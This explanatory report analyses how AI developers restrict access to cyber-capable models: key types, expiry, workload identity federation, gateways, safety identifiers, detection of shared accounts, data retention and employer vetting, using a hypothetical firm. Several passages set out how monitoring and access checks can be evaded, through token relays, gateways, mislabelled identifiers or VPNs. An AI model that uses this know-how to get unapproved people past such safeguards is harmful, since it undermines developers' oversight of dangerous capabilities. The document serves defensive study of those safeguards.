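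Customers can now use a phone app in place of the portable scanner. They scan a QR code and pass the phone's fingerprint or face check, according to Bloomberg's page for the app. The app is easier to use than the scanner but probably also easier to share. Many phones accept more than one person's fingerprint, so Ruth could add Joel's fingerprint to a spare phone and give him the phone.

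## API keys and automated use

Tarnbrook's overnight code scan runs with nobody present to enter a PIN or touch a security key, so the script needs a credential it can send by itself. This is usually an API key, a bearer credential that works from any machine unless an IP allowlist restricts it.

The rules on sharing are also looser for keys than for logins. OpenAI's general contract bans colleagues from sharing a login but not a key. A security team that uses one key for all its scripts may therefore be following the rules, even though the developer can't tell which team member wrote a prompt.

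### What a key shows about its user

How much the developer can tell about who is using an API key depends on the key's type. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes three types. A personal key acts as one user, with that user's permissions. A service account key acts as a service account, a named identity for a program instead of a person. A workspace key, an older type, belongs to a workspace and does not act as any user or service account. Anthropic's record of each key has a field for the user or service account, which is empty if the key has neither.

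A personal key is most like a login, but it identifies only its owner. If Ruth puts hers in the scanning script, the whole night shift's scans will look like her work, and the script will stop working when she leaves the company. Anthropic recommends a service account for a key "shared across multiple users". A service account gives Tarnbrook a clear record of which program used the model, but not of who was using the program.

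In Daybreak, OpenAI allows approved "users or services" to use a key from an approved project. Role settings control who gets Daybreak in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but they apply only to people who sign in through ChatGPT. Someone who signs in with an API key gets whatever the key's project allows, so an employee whom the owner left out could get the same reduced refusals with a copy of the key.

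### How often keys leak

The best recent count of leaked AI credentials comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub for passwords, keys and other credentials left in by mistake. In 2025 it found 1,275,105 newly leaked credentials for AI services, 81% more than in 2024. They included 113,000 keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked keys, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Part of the increase may come from better detection, since the company added many detectors for AI services during the year. Its "AI services" category includes search tools and other products that programmers connect to a model, as well as the models themselves. GitGuardian's report includes no figure for keys to restricted models.

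Figures for private code are more relevant to sharing inside a company. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 began entirely outside code, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira. If Ruth saves the key in a repository that Pellow's engineers can read, they may find it while reading the scanning script and assume they are allowed to use it.

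Contractors also leak keys. GitGuardian linked 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks to developers at 13 consulting firms, potentially affecting 1,203 customer companies. In May 2026, Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had kept a public GitHub repository that exposed credentials to several of the agency's highly privileged cloud accounts.

A single key can also end up in many places. After the Shai-Hulud 2 attack harvested credentials from programmers' computers and build servers, GitGuardian analyzed the data from 6,943 machines. Each credential that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Deleting one copy leaves the others usable, so the owner has to cancel the key itself. Owners often fail to do this. More than 64% of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January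 2026.

### Limiting a key to one project

The simplest way to reduce the damage from leaked keys is to prevent most keys from accessing the restricted model. Both developers do this by approving only part of a company's account. If a key leaks from the Tarnbrook marketing team's chatbot, it gives access only to ordinary models, because the chatbot runs in a workspace or project that isn't approved.

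Neither developer lets a company attach its cyber program to the default workspace or project, the one that exists before anyone creates another. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but its account design suggests one. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, every service account automatically belongs to the default workspace. If Pavel could approve that workspace, he might accidentally give the restricted model to every automated program in the company.

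Anthropic also offers keys that work in every workspace their user or service account can access. Software using such a key specifies the workspace in each request. For its restricted programs, Anthropic tells customers who get an access error to check that the credential is "scoped to the workspace". It is safer for Pavel to create a key for the approved workspace alone, since he then has fewer keys to worry about.

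Limiting a key in this way controls which models it can access, but not who can use it, so the copy in Pellow's repository works as well as the original.

### Keys that expire

An expiry date limits how long a copied key works. When Pavel creates an Anthropic key, he can choose 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period or no expiry, and he can't change this later. Tarnbrook can also set a maximum key lifetime for the whole organization, which prevents him from choosing no expiry.

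Suppose a key lasts seven days and leaks *t* days after Pavel creates it. The copy works for 7 − *t* days. If the leak is equally likely at any point in the key's life, the copy works for 3.5 days on average and 7 at most. The chance that it works for more than *x* days is

1 − x/7,

so a thief has a 71% chance of getting more than two days. In practice leaks are probably more common early on, because people tend to paste a key into a chat or a file on the day they receive it. The average would then be closer to seven days than the formula suggests.

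The table repeats this calculation for other credential lifetimes. The two shortest are typical of the temporary tokens described below. The last column shows roughly how many times an insider would have to pass on a new credential to maintain an outsider's access for a year.

| Credential lifetime | Average life of a leaked copy | Longest life | Handovers in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 12 |
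| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 52 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 365 |
| 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 2,920 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 8,760 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 52,560 |

Expiring API keys after seven days works reasonably well against a thief who has a single key or a former employee who kept one. It does little against someone still inside the company, because an approved user could easily send an unapproved colleague the new key every week. If the team posts each new key in the same chat channel, everyone there gets it, including people who joined the channel for other reasons.

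Short-lived keys can also inconvenience honest users. Anthropic e-mails a seven-day key's creator one day before it expires. If that person is on holiday, the overnight scan may fail until somebody makes a new key. This gives a busy team a reason to automate the replacement, which is roughly what the next method does.

### Replacing stored keys with short-lived tokens

Workload identity federation lets a workload (a running program, such as the overnight scan) authenticate without a stored key. The method resembles single sign-on, except that the computer system running the program confirms the program's identity.

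Pavel has to set up three things first. He creates a service account for the scan and adds it to the approved workspace. He registers the host, for example Amazon's cloud or GitHub, so that Anthropic knows which public keys to use when it checks the host's signatures. Then he writes a rule that links a particular program on that host to the service account. After that, each run goes like this:

1. The host gives the program a signed statement of its identity, which expires after a short time.
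2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the program matches the rule.
4. Anthropic returns a temporary token that acts as the service account in one workspace.
5. The program sends this token with its requests and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

By default, Anthropic accepts a statement with a unique number only once, so someone who finds a used one in an old log can't exchange it for a token. If a thief used a statement before the program did, the program's attempt would fail, and Pavel would see the reason in the account's authentication history.

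Pavel can set a token lifetime of between one minute and 24 hours. The default is one hour, though Anthropic fills in ten minutes in its setup form. The host's statement also limits the lifetime. If Pavel sets *L* seconds and the statement has *R* seconds left, the token lasts

max(60, min(L, 2R)) seconds.

If the setting is one hour and the statement has ten minutes left, the program gets a 20-minute token. According to Anthropic's *WIF reference*, a statement can last at most an hour by default, so the longest token a company can get without changing that limit is about two hours, even if the rule allows 24.

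OpenAI is somewhat stricter. Under its *Workload identity token exchange*, a token lasts at most one hour and expires no later than the identity statement exchanged for it. OpenAI also issues no refresh token, which would let a program renew its access without the host.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

As of early December 2026, Anthropic requires companies to turn off API keys in any Claude Console workspace with Red Team or Specialized Access. Workspaces with Defense Access can use keys that expire within seven days, but from December 15 they won't be allowed any API keys. Anthropic recommends that customers move to workload identity federation now. A workspace that doesn't meet the rule stays inactive, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely on Pavel's word about API keys, whereas it does for background checks.

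Applicants for the two upper tiers must also declare that they replace API keys at least every seven days. This seems odd for workspaces that can't use keys. The declaration may cover keys used elsewhere in the company, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

By contrast, OpenAI's Daybreak onboarding guide tells customers to use an API key from the approved project and sets no maximum lifetime for the key. Federation is optional. The default IP allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber limits where a key works but not how long it lasts.

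| | Anthropic, Claude Console | OpenAI, API projects |
|---|---|---|
| Where approval applies | Chosen workspaces, never the default one | Chosen projects, never the default one |
| API keys, higher tiers | Turned off | Allowed for Daybreak Red |
| API keys, lowest tier | Seven days at most; none from December 15 | Allowed for Daybreak Blue |
| Lifetime of a federated token | 1 minute to 24 hours; 1 hour by default | 1 hour at most |
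| Can the token outlive the host's statement? | Yes, within limits | No |

Anthropic's rule protects better against a forgotten key in an old script. Its advantage is smaller against deliberate sharing, because someone with continuing access can keep supplying tokens. Okta, which sells identity systems, argues for short-lived tokens in a discussion of resold access and calls static keys "the currency of the gray market". But a relay can resell access without giving customers the developer's key. One relay that Okta examined issued keys for its own service and forwarded customers' requests, so they wouldn't notice if the relay renewed a token every hour.

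### Where federation can fail

A federated token is still a bearer credential, so anyone who holds it can use it until it expires. Ruth could write a script that sends Joel each new token, or she could share whatever the program uses to get its statements. Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier can undermine the arrangement. If the scan logs in to its cloud host with a password stored in a file, anyone who copies that password may be able to spend months requesting new statements and exchanging them for tokens. Tarnbrook would have replaced one permanent credential with another, and Anthropic would see only valid tokens.

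A loosely written rule can also let in too many people. Pavel can require an exact program name or accept every name that begins with certain characters. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example rule in which one part accepts any job from one GitHub repository and another part limits it to the main version of the code. If Pavel forgot the second part, anyone who could start a job from that repository might be able to send their own prompts. Everyone who can change the code would then have access, though Anthropic or OpenAI has never heard of them and Pavel may not have considered them.

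An old API key can also stay in use by accident. Anthropic's software checks for a key before it tries federation, so if somebody leaves the old key in a program's settings, the program keeps using it and everything appears to work. Anthropic therefore tells customers to remove the key from the settings, and to delete it once federation is working. In a workspace that doesn't allow keys, the mistake should show up quickly because requests will fail.

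Ruth still needs to run small tools from her own laptop. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes a command that lets her log in as herself instead of using a key. This ties her requests to her name, but the login saves a temporary token and a refresh token in a file on the laptop. If she copied the file to Joel's computer, he might be able to renew his access without asking her again.

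### One identity for many people

Suppose Tarnbrook avoids all these mistakes and then sets up a gateway, an internal server that passes staff requests on to AI models. Companies have good reasons to do this, since a gateway can track spending, keep a single log and spare staff from handling credentials. Tarnbrook's gateway has its own service account, gets a new token every ten minutes and runs exactly the code that Pavel approved. It passes every check regardless of whether 12 or 1,200 people use it.

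An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, can have the same effect. Tarnbrook's agent might run in the security team's chat channel and examine any suspicious file that someone posts. If Pavel invites Pellow's engineers to the channel to discuss an incident, they can use the restricted model by typing a message, even though nobody has given them a login, key or token.

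Gateways also make seat limits harder to apply, because people who use the model only through a gateway presumably don't fill a seat, even though they write prompts.

OpenAI lets companies run automated Codex jobs under a person's identity. A single rule can connect several outside programs to one ChatGPT user or service account. If an administrator chose an employee's account, OpenAI would record all of those programs as that employee. OpenAI recommends a dedicated identity for each application, which at least separates the programs from the employee and from one another.

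### Telling the developer who sent a request

A gateway can label each request to show which of its users wrote it. OpenAI calls this label a safety identifier. It should stay the same each time a person uses the gateway, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to make it by hashing the person's username or e-mail address. Hashing turns text into a code that is always the same for the same text but can't be turned back into it.

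For example, Joel logs in to Tarnbrook's gateway at 2:14 a.m. and asks for a working exploit for a flaw in a payment terminal. The gateway identifies him, adds its own token and sends the prompt to OpenAI. If the gateway uses safety identifiers, it also sends a code, shortened here to 5e91c0.

| | Without an identifier | With an identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Credential OpenAI receives | Valid token for the gateway | Valid token for the gateway |
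| Information about the user | None | 5e91c0 |
| Requests OpenAI can group with this one | Everything from the gateway | Everything labeled 5e91c0 |
| Narrowest target for a warning or block | The gateway | 5e91c0 |
| How Tarnbrook finds Joel | Searches its own log, if it has one | Looks up the code |

If the prompt worries OpenAI, the identifier lets it check whether the same person has made similar requests before. OpenAI can also send Tarnbrook a warning about 5e91c0 without cutting off Ruth. But the identifier doesn't show that the user is a contractor, or that nobody at OpenAI has approved him. OpenAI would have to ask Tarnbrook for that information.

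A simple hash doesn't hide Joel's identity completely. If OpenAI knew or guessed his e-mail address, it could hash the address the same way and see whether the codes matched. Tarnbrook could prevent this by mixing a secret value into the calculation, though only Tarnbrook could then connect the code to a name.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. Anthropic has a similar optional field for an ID without personal details, which it may use to help detect abuse. Anthropic is also testing user profiles, which let a platform state whether a profile represents one person or a company to which the platform resells access. A profile can include a country and a hashed e-mail address.

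Agents make it harder to decide whom to identify. When Joel asks the chat agent to examine a file, the gateway can send his code. A scan that starts automatically at midnight has no user at that moment, so the most accurate code may be one for the scan itself. If a customer's support message to Tarnbrook triggers the agent, the customer's words may reach the model even though the request carries an employee's code or the agent's.

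In all these cases, the developer depends on the customer to send the right label. Joel logs in to Tarnbrook's gateway, not to OpenAI, so OpenAI has no login to compare with the code. Tarnbrook could label every request as Ruth's, or invent a new code each time, and the requests would still work. It could also mislabel requests in good faith. If the night shift shares one gateway login, a gateway that works correctly will still send the same code for all of them. Anthropic doesn't require the identifiers that platforms put in its user profiles to be unique.

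Honest customers have a reason to send accurate user identifiers. OpenRouter, which offers models from many developers, forwards all of an account's requests that lack identifiers under one shared identity. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns that one person's misuse can then lead a developer to block the whole account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* similarly argues that identifiers let a developer act against one user instead of a whole team. A company hiding outsiders has the opposite incentive, since accurate identifiers would make the extra people easier to count.

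Tarnbrook's sign-on system could sign a statement identifying the user for every request, which would stop the people who run the gateway from making up names on their own. This wouldn't stop Tarnbrook itself from misleading OpenAI, because it controls both the sign-on system and the gateway.

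## Spotting shared accounts in usage records

A developer that can't confirm who is typing can still compare an account's activity this week with its activity last month. If someone starts using the account at night, from a new laptop and in a different writing style, it may be shared. This anomaly review finds some shared accounts, but every signal it uses also has common innocent causes. If only a small fraction of accounts are shared, most of the accounts it flags will probably not be shared.

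### From a log record to a decision

Each login and each request leaves a record. Suppose Tarnbrook's office is in London, and Ruth's seat produces these records one Tuesday:

| Time in London | Event | Network location | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Login | Tarnbrook's office | Windows laptop |
| 09:10 to 12:40 | 34 prompts about a phishing e-mail | Tarnbrook's office | Windows laptop |
| 13:15 | Login | Singapore | Mac |
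| 13:20 to 21:50 | 120 prompts about malware | Singapore | Mac |
| 14:05 to 17:30 | 22 prompts about the phishing e-mail | Tarnbrook's office | Windows laptop |

Developers already collect most of the usage data needed to spot shared accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found that all four count the tokens in each request and can trace requests to a customer's account.

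To judge whether the Singapore login is odd, a reviewer needs a baseline, a summary of the seat's usual behavior. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020), researchers from Berkeley, Columbia and the security company Barracuda Networks built one for each user from that person's usual login locations and browsers. Some websites compare every login with a similar baseline and ask for new proof of identity if too much has changed. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, 2022) studied this method on a service with 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts.

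A baseline can also cover how someone writes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), an analysis of chatbot logs, found that people's prompting habits tend to persist. It cites research in which users' choice of words settled within their first three to five conversations, so a developer may need only a few days of use to learn someone's habits.

An API key's baseline usually reflects the activity of a program. Tarnbrook's overnight scan sends similar requests from the same server at the same hour, so a person typing questions with the scan's key would stand out more than a second person using Ruth's login. A key behind a company gateway has no such regular pattern because it carries many people's prompts.

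The next step is to turn a change in behavior into a score. Lee and Kim (2026), in *You Are Not My Teammate*, did this for the online game League of Legends, where some players let a stronger player use their account to raise their rank. They summarized each account's play as 12 numbers, such as how often the player took each position on the team. They calculated these for a baseline of 20 matches and for the five matches that followed, and put all the numbers on a common scale. The score is the distance between the two sets,

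d = √((b₁ − r₁)² + (b₂ − r₂)² + … + (b₁₂ − r₁₂)²),

where the *b* values come from the baseline and the *r* values from the recent matches. If one number changed by 3 units, another by 4, and the rest stayed the same, the score would be √(9 + 16) = 5. Lee and Kim treated any account above 4.62 as suspicious, because scores became sparse beyond that point.

The method flagged 15 of 100 accounts. Nobody knew how many of the 15 had really changed hands, so we can't calculate a success rate or a false-alarm rate from this result. In a separate trial, ten owners deliberately changed their style of play, and the method detected eight of them. This is decent evidence that it can detect a change of style, but the change may be different when a new player uses the account than when the owner is following instructions.

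Lee and Kim also point out that the test can miss long-running sharing. The baseline always covers the 20 matches just before the recent ones, so if a borrower keeps playing, their matches eventually become part of it. The problem is worse for Tarnbrook's night shift, which has shared one login from the start, so its baseline has never reflected just one person's use.

Finally, someone has to decide what happens when a score is high. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) proposes three outcomes for cloud accounts. Below 50 points, the session continues. From 50 points, the user has to pass an additional sign-in check, and from 80, the system restricts the session and alerts the security team. Pandey, Singh and Pathak tested this only on synthetic records, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how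 well it would work on real accounts. Ruth could also complete the additional check for Joel.

### Signals from logins

Simultaneous sessions are one of the more obvious signs of sharing. On the Tuesday in the table, Ruth's seat was active in London and Singapore all afternoon. But one person can easily have two sessions, for example on an office laptop and on a home computer still running a long task. Sharing can also leave no visible overlap. *Minimally Intrusive Access Management to Content Delivery Networks* (2024), which deals with online video, warns that some monitoring tools can't distinguish sessions that use the same token. If Joel copied Ruth's session token, and the service didn't bind sessions to a device, there might be no second login to find.

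Implausible travel means two uses of an account that are too far apart, given the time between them, for one person to have made both. Ruth's seat appeared to be used in London and Singapore, about 10,900 km apart, within 35 minutes, which would require travelling at nearly 19,000 km/h. *Trackly* (2026), which describes a monitoring service, sets the limit at 1,000 km/h, a little faster than an airliner.

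The usual innocent explanation is a VPN, a service that sends a user's traffic through another location, so Ruth may never have left London. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes a set of travel alerts made for experiments with security analysts and modeled on real alerts at a university. The false alarms in the set involve VPNs, mobile phones, rented servers, and journeys that took only slightly less than the typical time between two cities.

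A speed limit also misses account sharing between people who are near each other. If Joel works 40 km from Ruth, their logins would have to be less than two and a half minutes apart to exceed the 1,000 km/h limit.

A new device is weak evidence too, since people replace laptops and switch browsers. The security software company CrowdStrike offers to alert companies when a ChatGPT Enterprise user's browser or operating system changes unexpectedly. If Tarnbrook gave the whole team new laptops, every seat could set off that alert the same morning.

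Many people can also appear to be in one place. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) lists VPNs, proxies and company gateways among the systems that put large numbers of users behind a single address. If everyone at Tarnbrook reaches the internet through one office address, Joel can use Ruth's login at the next desk without changing the location in her records. If he also uses her laptop, the recorded device won't change either.

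### Signals from the work itself

An account that sends prompts at every hour for a week is probably used by several people or a program, because most people sleep. Night use alone is weaker evidence, since the account holder may have changed shifts. AI agents make working hours harder to interpret, because a task someone starts at six in the evening may still be sending requests at dawn. Reviewers would have to separate what a person typed from what the agent sent afterwards.

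Volume has similar problems. The online video study counted each user's network addresses, but people often switch networks for good reasons, so *Minimally Intrusive Access Management to Content Delivery Networks* also counts requests. A relay selling access to hundreds of customers would probably stand out on both measures. But Ruth would also send far more prompts than usual in the week after a break-in, while the afternoon of borrowed access in Joel's case might add very few.

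Unrelated topics can be better evidence of sharing. If requests from one account cover malware, a shopping website and Portuguese tax law on the same day, strangers may be using it, or it may belong to an engineer who helps other departments. This signal is better for detecting resale than sharing between colleagues, because a colleague who borrows a login often does the same kind of work as its owner.

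### Telling people apart by their prompts

Writing style is the signal most closely tied to the person typing. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested how well it identifies who wrote a prompt, using 20,680 prompts, 20 from each of 1,034 ChatGPT users. Half of the prompts were no longer than about 98 characters. When a prompt came from one of about 830 known users, the best system picked the right user 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a random guess.

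This is impressive for such short texts, but in the test, one of the 830 was certain to have written the prompt. A developer checking Ruth's seat usually can't assume that the writer is anyone it has seen before.

Patel and colleagues also tried to recognize outsiders, with much worse results. When set to make both kinds of error equally often, the best method rejected 38% of genuine prompts and accepted 38% of strangers' prompts. A stricter setting would accept fewer strangers' prompts but reject more genuine ones. The researchers compared each stranger with the most similar known user, so a comparison with Ruth alone would probably do better.

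A reviewer could combine many prompts so that random errors partly cancel out. But Patel and colleagues say that people's style shifts with the topic. For example, they say someone might write shorter, more commanding sentences when asking for code. If Ruth moves from writing reports to writing scripts, dozens of her prompts may look like someone else's at once.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) compared whole conversations to see whether a developer could recognize people who use its models through an anonymizing service. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and one of their methods matched each new conversation to the most similar older one. They tried this on programmers' sessions with coding agents and on general chatbot conversations.

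| | Coding agents | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Known users in the test | About 30 | About 500 to 1,500 |
| Known users correctly matched at least once | 50% to 75% | Up to 10% |
| Same, by random guessing | At most 5% | At most 1% |
| Strangers wrongly matched at least once | 10% | 10% |

The results for coding agents look useful for restricted models, since much security work involves code. However, the test included only about 30 people, and it counted a person as found if the method matched just one of their conversations correctly, even if it got the others wrong. The method may also have matched projects more than people. The researchers removed file paths and the names of code repositories, but a programmer who works on the same software every week still asks about the same things. If Joel used Ruth's login to work on Ruth's project, his conversations could therefore look a lot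 like hers.

The same researchers also grouped conversations by author without using names, which is closer to the case of the night shift's shared login. Their groupings scored roughly 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple guesses. That might be accurate enough to suspect that several people use an account, but not to count them.

People can also disguise their writing style or imitate someone else's. The two studies found different results on how much rewriting helps them do this, so a developer shouldn't treat a matching style as proof that the right person wrote a prompt.

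### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if few seats were shared. Suppose a developer has 10,000 seats, of which 100 are shared, and its detector catches 90% of the shared seats and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 90 shared seats and 198 unshared ones, so only about 31% of its flags would be correct.

In general, if *p* is the fraction of seats that are shared, *s* the fraction of those that the detector catches and *f* the fraction of honest seats it flags, the chance that a flag is right is

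ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common sharing is. If there were 500 shared seats instead of 100, about 70% of flags would be correct, but with ten, only about 4% would be. A developer that doesn't know the real number can't work out in advance how far to trust its flags.

The error rates in this example are also optimistic. If a detector caught 80% of shared seats but flagged 15% of unshared ones, about 5% of its flags would be right. The 80% and 15% are roughly the rates in the League of Legends study, if all 15 flagged accounts were unshared.

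Frequent checks produce more false flags. If the detector ran every week and its mistakes were random, 65% of honest users would get at least one false flag within a year. In practice, the same people, such as those who use a VPN every day, would probably get most of the false flags.

A second signal can make flags much more reliable. Suppose the developer acts only if another detector with the same accuracy also flags the seat, and the two make their mistakes independently. The second detector also flags 81 of the 90 correctly flagged seats but only about four of the 198 wrongly flagged ones, so about 95% of the seats flagged by both are shared. However, the developer now misses 19 shared seats instead of ten.

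Real signals are seldom independent, because one event often triggers several of them. In the scoring system of Pandey and colleagues, logging in from an unfamiliar country can add up to 22 points by lowering the reputation of the user's network address, and another 4 for unusual geography. If Ruth flies to Singapore on business, she may also log in at hours that are unusual for her, which adds 18 points, for a total of up to 44. If she takes a new laptop, she could get another 14 points and have to sign in again.

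The next table shows how much this matters in the example of 10,000 seats. In each row, the second detector confirms 81 correct flags.

| Share of wrong flags that the second detector confirms | Wrong flags left | Chance that a remaining flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent mistakes) | 4 | 95% |
| 20% | 40 | 67% |
| 50% | 99 | 45% |
| 80% | 158 | 34% |

It is therefore better to combine different kinds of evidence. A single trip could explain both a strange location and a strange hour. A strange location is much harder to explain when Ruth's calendar shows that she spent the day in London meetings, though a VPN could still be the cause.

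Most flags may be wrong, so it makes more sense to ask Pavel about a single flag than to cut off a team over it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw an organization's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and doing so by mistake could stop the team's work during an attack.

### Finding networks of linked accounts

A developer can also look for accounts that resemble one another. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes a system that links two accounts if they use the same network address within a short time. It then groups all accounts that are linked directly or indirectly and treats large groups as suspicious. If accounts A and B share an address, and B and C share another, all three belong to one group even though A and C share no address.

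Tarnbrook's security team would also form a group, because everyone uses the office address. A developer has to allow for known company networks or look for other links, such as a shared payment card. Fraudsters can also buy a fresh address for each account, but this costs them money.

The largest published example for AI models is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of distillation, meaning training their own models on Claude's answers. The labs had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

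The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which wouldn't look strange for a programmer who uses Claude regularly. They stood out because of what they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns. Elsewhere, hundreds of accounts together sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

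Anthropic then used network addresses and request metadata (the technical details sent with a prompt) to identify who was behind the accounts. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot had used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as a single operation. Anthropic doesn't report how many legitimate accounts its methods flagged, and its count of fraudulent accounts includes only those it found.

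Large networks of accounts give investigators more chances to find a traceable mistake, such as a reused payment card. If one account in 1,000 had such a mistake, a network of 20,000 would produce about 20 leads. Copying a model also takes huge numbers of similar prompts, which are hard to hide.

When Joel borrows Ruth's seat, there is no second account to link to hers. Tarnbrook pays for the seat with its own card, and Joel uses it for Tarnbrook's work. The group that reportedly used Mythos Preview through a supplier's environment didn't need a network of fake accounts either. Success against networks like MiniMax's is therefore weak evidence that a developer would notice a single contractor using a borrowed login.

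Even large networks can be hard to analyze if they mix many customers' traffic. Qian argues that a harmful project would be much less visible than coordinated spam if it were split into innocent-looking steps and spread over several relay accounts.

### How long developers keep the records

A developer that deletes each prompt right after answering it can't compare one week's prompts with the next. For this reason, Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers of its most capable models, which it calls covered models. It added Claude Mythos 5.2 to them on November 9, 2026. Anthropic keeps this material for at least 30 days and can keep it longer for a safety investigation or if the law requires it, according to its *Covered Models*.

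Some customers had "zero data retention" contracts, under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Anthropic now states in its terms that its right to keep and review data from covered models overrides those zero-retention promises. But it can grant exemptions, and an exempt organization may use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without Anthropic keeping its data.

Ansari compared how long developers keep data to look for abuse. OpenAI's default was 30 days. Google's was 90 days, or 60 for certain models, including Claude Mythos, that it offers under an extra safety agreement. OpenAI customers can apply for zero data retention, but approval for OpenAI's Daybreak program doesn't include it by default.

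Thirty days of stored prompts should be enough to notice that a different person began using a seat last week. Older prompts would also be less useful for comparison, since Pham and colleagues found that matching became less accurate as the known conversations aged. The short period is a bigger problem for detecting sharing that has gone on for months, because every stored prompt then comes from a time when two people were already using the seat.

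Anthropic's staff can't read stored prompts by default, which limits the prompts' usefulness. Automated systems assess the data first, and a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when it is flagged for potential harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access, as explained in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

These limits protect customers' privacy, but they also mean a reviewer may never see a borrowed seat. If Joel uses Ruth's login to analyze malware for Tarnbrook, the work is what Anthropic approved, so it contains nothing that a filter for harmful content should flag.

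The Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated flags by default. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which many companies use Claude, doesn't yet support this review. As of early December 2026, Anthropic therefore admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention. It plans to let other Bedrock customers apply once they can use a new system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

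### What the developer and the employer can see

The developer and the employer see different parts of the same activity. The table shows what each could normally check about Ruth's seat.

| Evidence | Developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Yes, if it keeps them and its rules allow review | Often, depending on the product and its settings |
| Similar activity at other customers | Yes | No |
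| Payment methods shared with other customers | Yes | No |
| The computer behind an office address or gateway | Usually not | Yes, if it keeps network logs |
| Work schedules, holidays and building entry records | No | Yes |
| Who Joel is and why he needs access | Only if someone explains | Yes |

Tarnbrook can settle some cases in minutes. If Ruth's seat is in use while she is on a flight without internet access, another person or a program is probably using it. A similar mismatch exposed the developer who mailed his login token to China.

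Employers can get much of the evidence they need from the AI services. CrowdStrike's product, for instance, checks ChatGPT Enterprise logs for simultaneous logins from untrusted networks and unusual VPN sign-ins. Anthropic requires customers on its Team and Enterprise plans to tell their users that the customer can access and control the data they submit.

Both developers are moving more of the review to their customers. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic is introducing in phases from fall 2026, a company can store the records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems search them for serious misuse and signs of stolen or leaked credentials, then send any flags directly to the company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that no Anthropic employee has to review them.

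OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. The customer can investigate with its own records and decide whether to send OpenAI more information (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). OpenAI can still use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account.

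Sending flags to the employer makes sense when a login is stolen, because Tarnbrook wants to stop the thief and knows where Ruth was that day. It works less well if Ruth's manager told her to lend Joel the login, because the manager may be the person who investigates the flag. Neither developer has said whether ordinary lending between colleagues would trigger a flag. Anthropic mentions only stolen and leaked credentials, and OpenAI hasn't published its list of categories.

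## What vetting an organization does not establish

Anthropic and OpenAI ask people who apply for a restricted model on their own to prove their identity. When access goes through a company, they check the company and let it choose its users, though they could ask each user for the same proof. Employers can usually judge their own staff better than an AI developer can. But this leaves the developer with little direct knowledge of its users, and some employers don't know who their workers are either.

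### The case for relying on the employer

Ruth's manager at Tarnbrook interviewed her, spoke to her previous employer and has seen her work for four years. If Anthropic checked her itself, it would learn that her passport looks genuine and that her face matches the photograph, but almost nothing about whether she is likely to misuse an exploit.

If something goes wrong, Tarnbrook can also lock Ruth out, dismiss her or take her to court, whereas a developer can do little more than end her access. Tarnbrook has good reasons to act, since the whole team could lose access over one person's misconduct, and OpenAI's cyber addendum can make the company pay for resulting claims. Government contractors have another reason. In Holland & Knight's *FBI Investigating North Korean Remote IT Staffer Working for U.S. Agency* (2026), the attorney Megan Mocho warns that companies that vet remote workers poorly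 risk liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money from contractors that defraud it.

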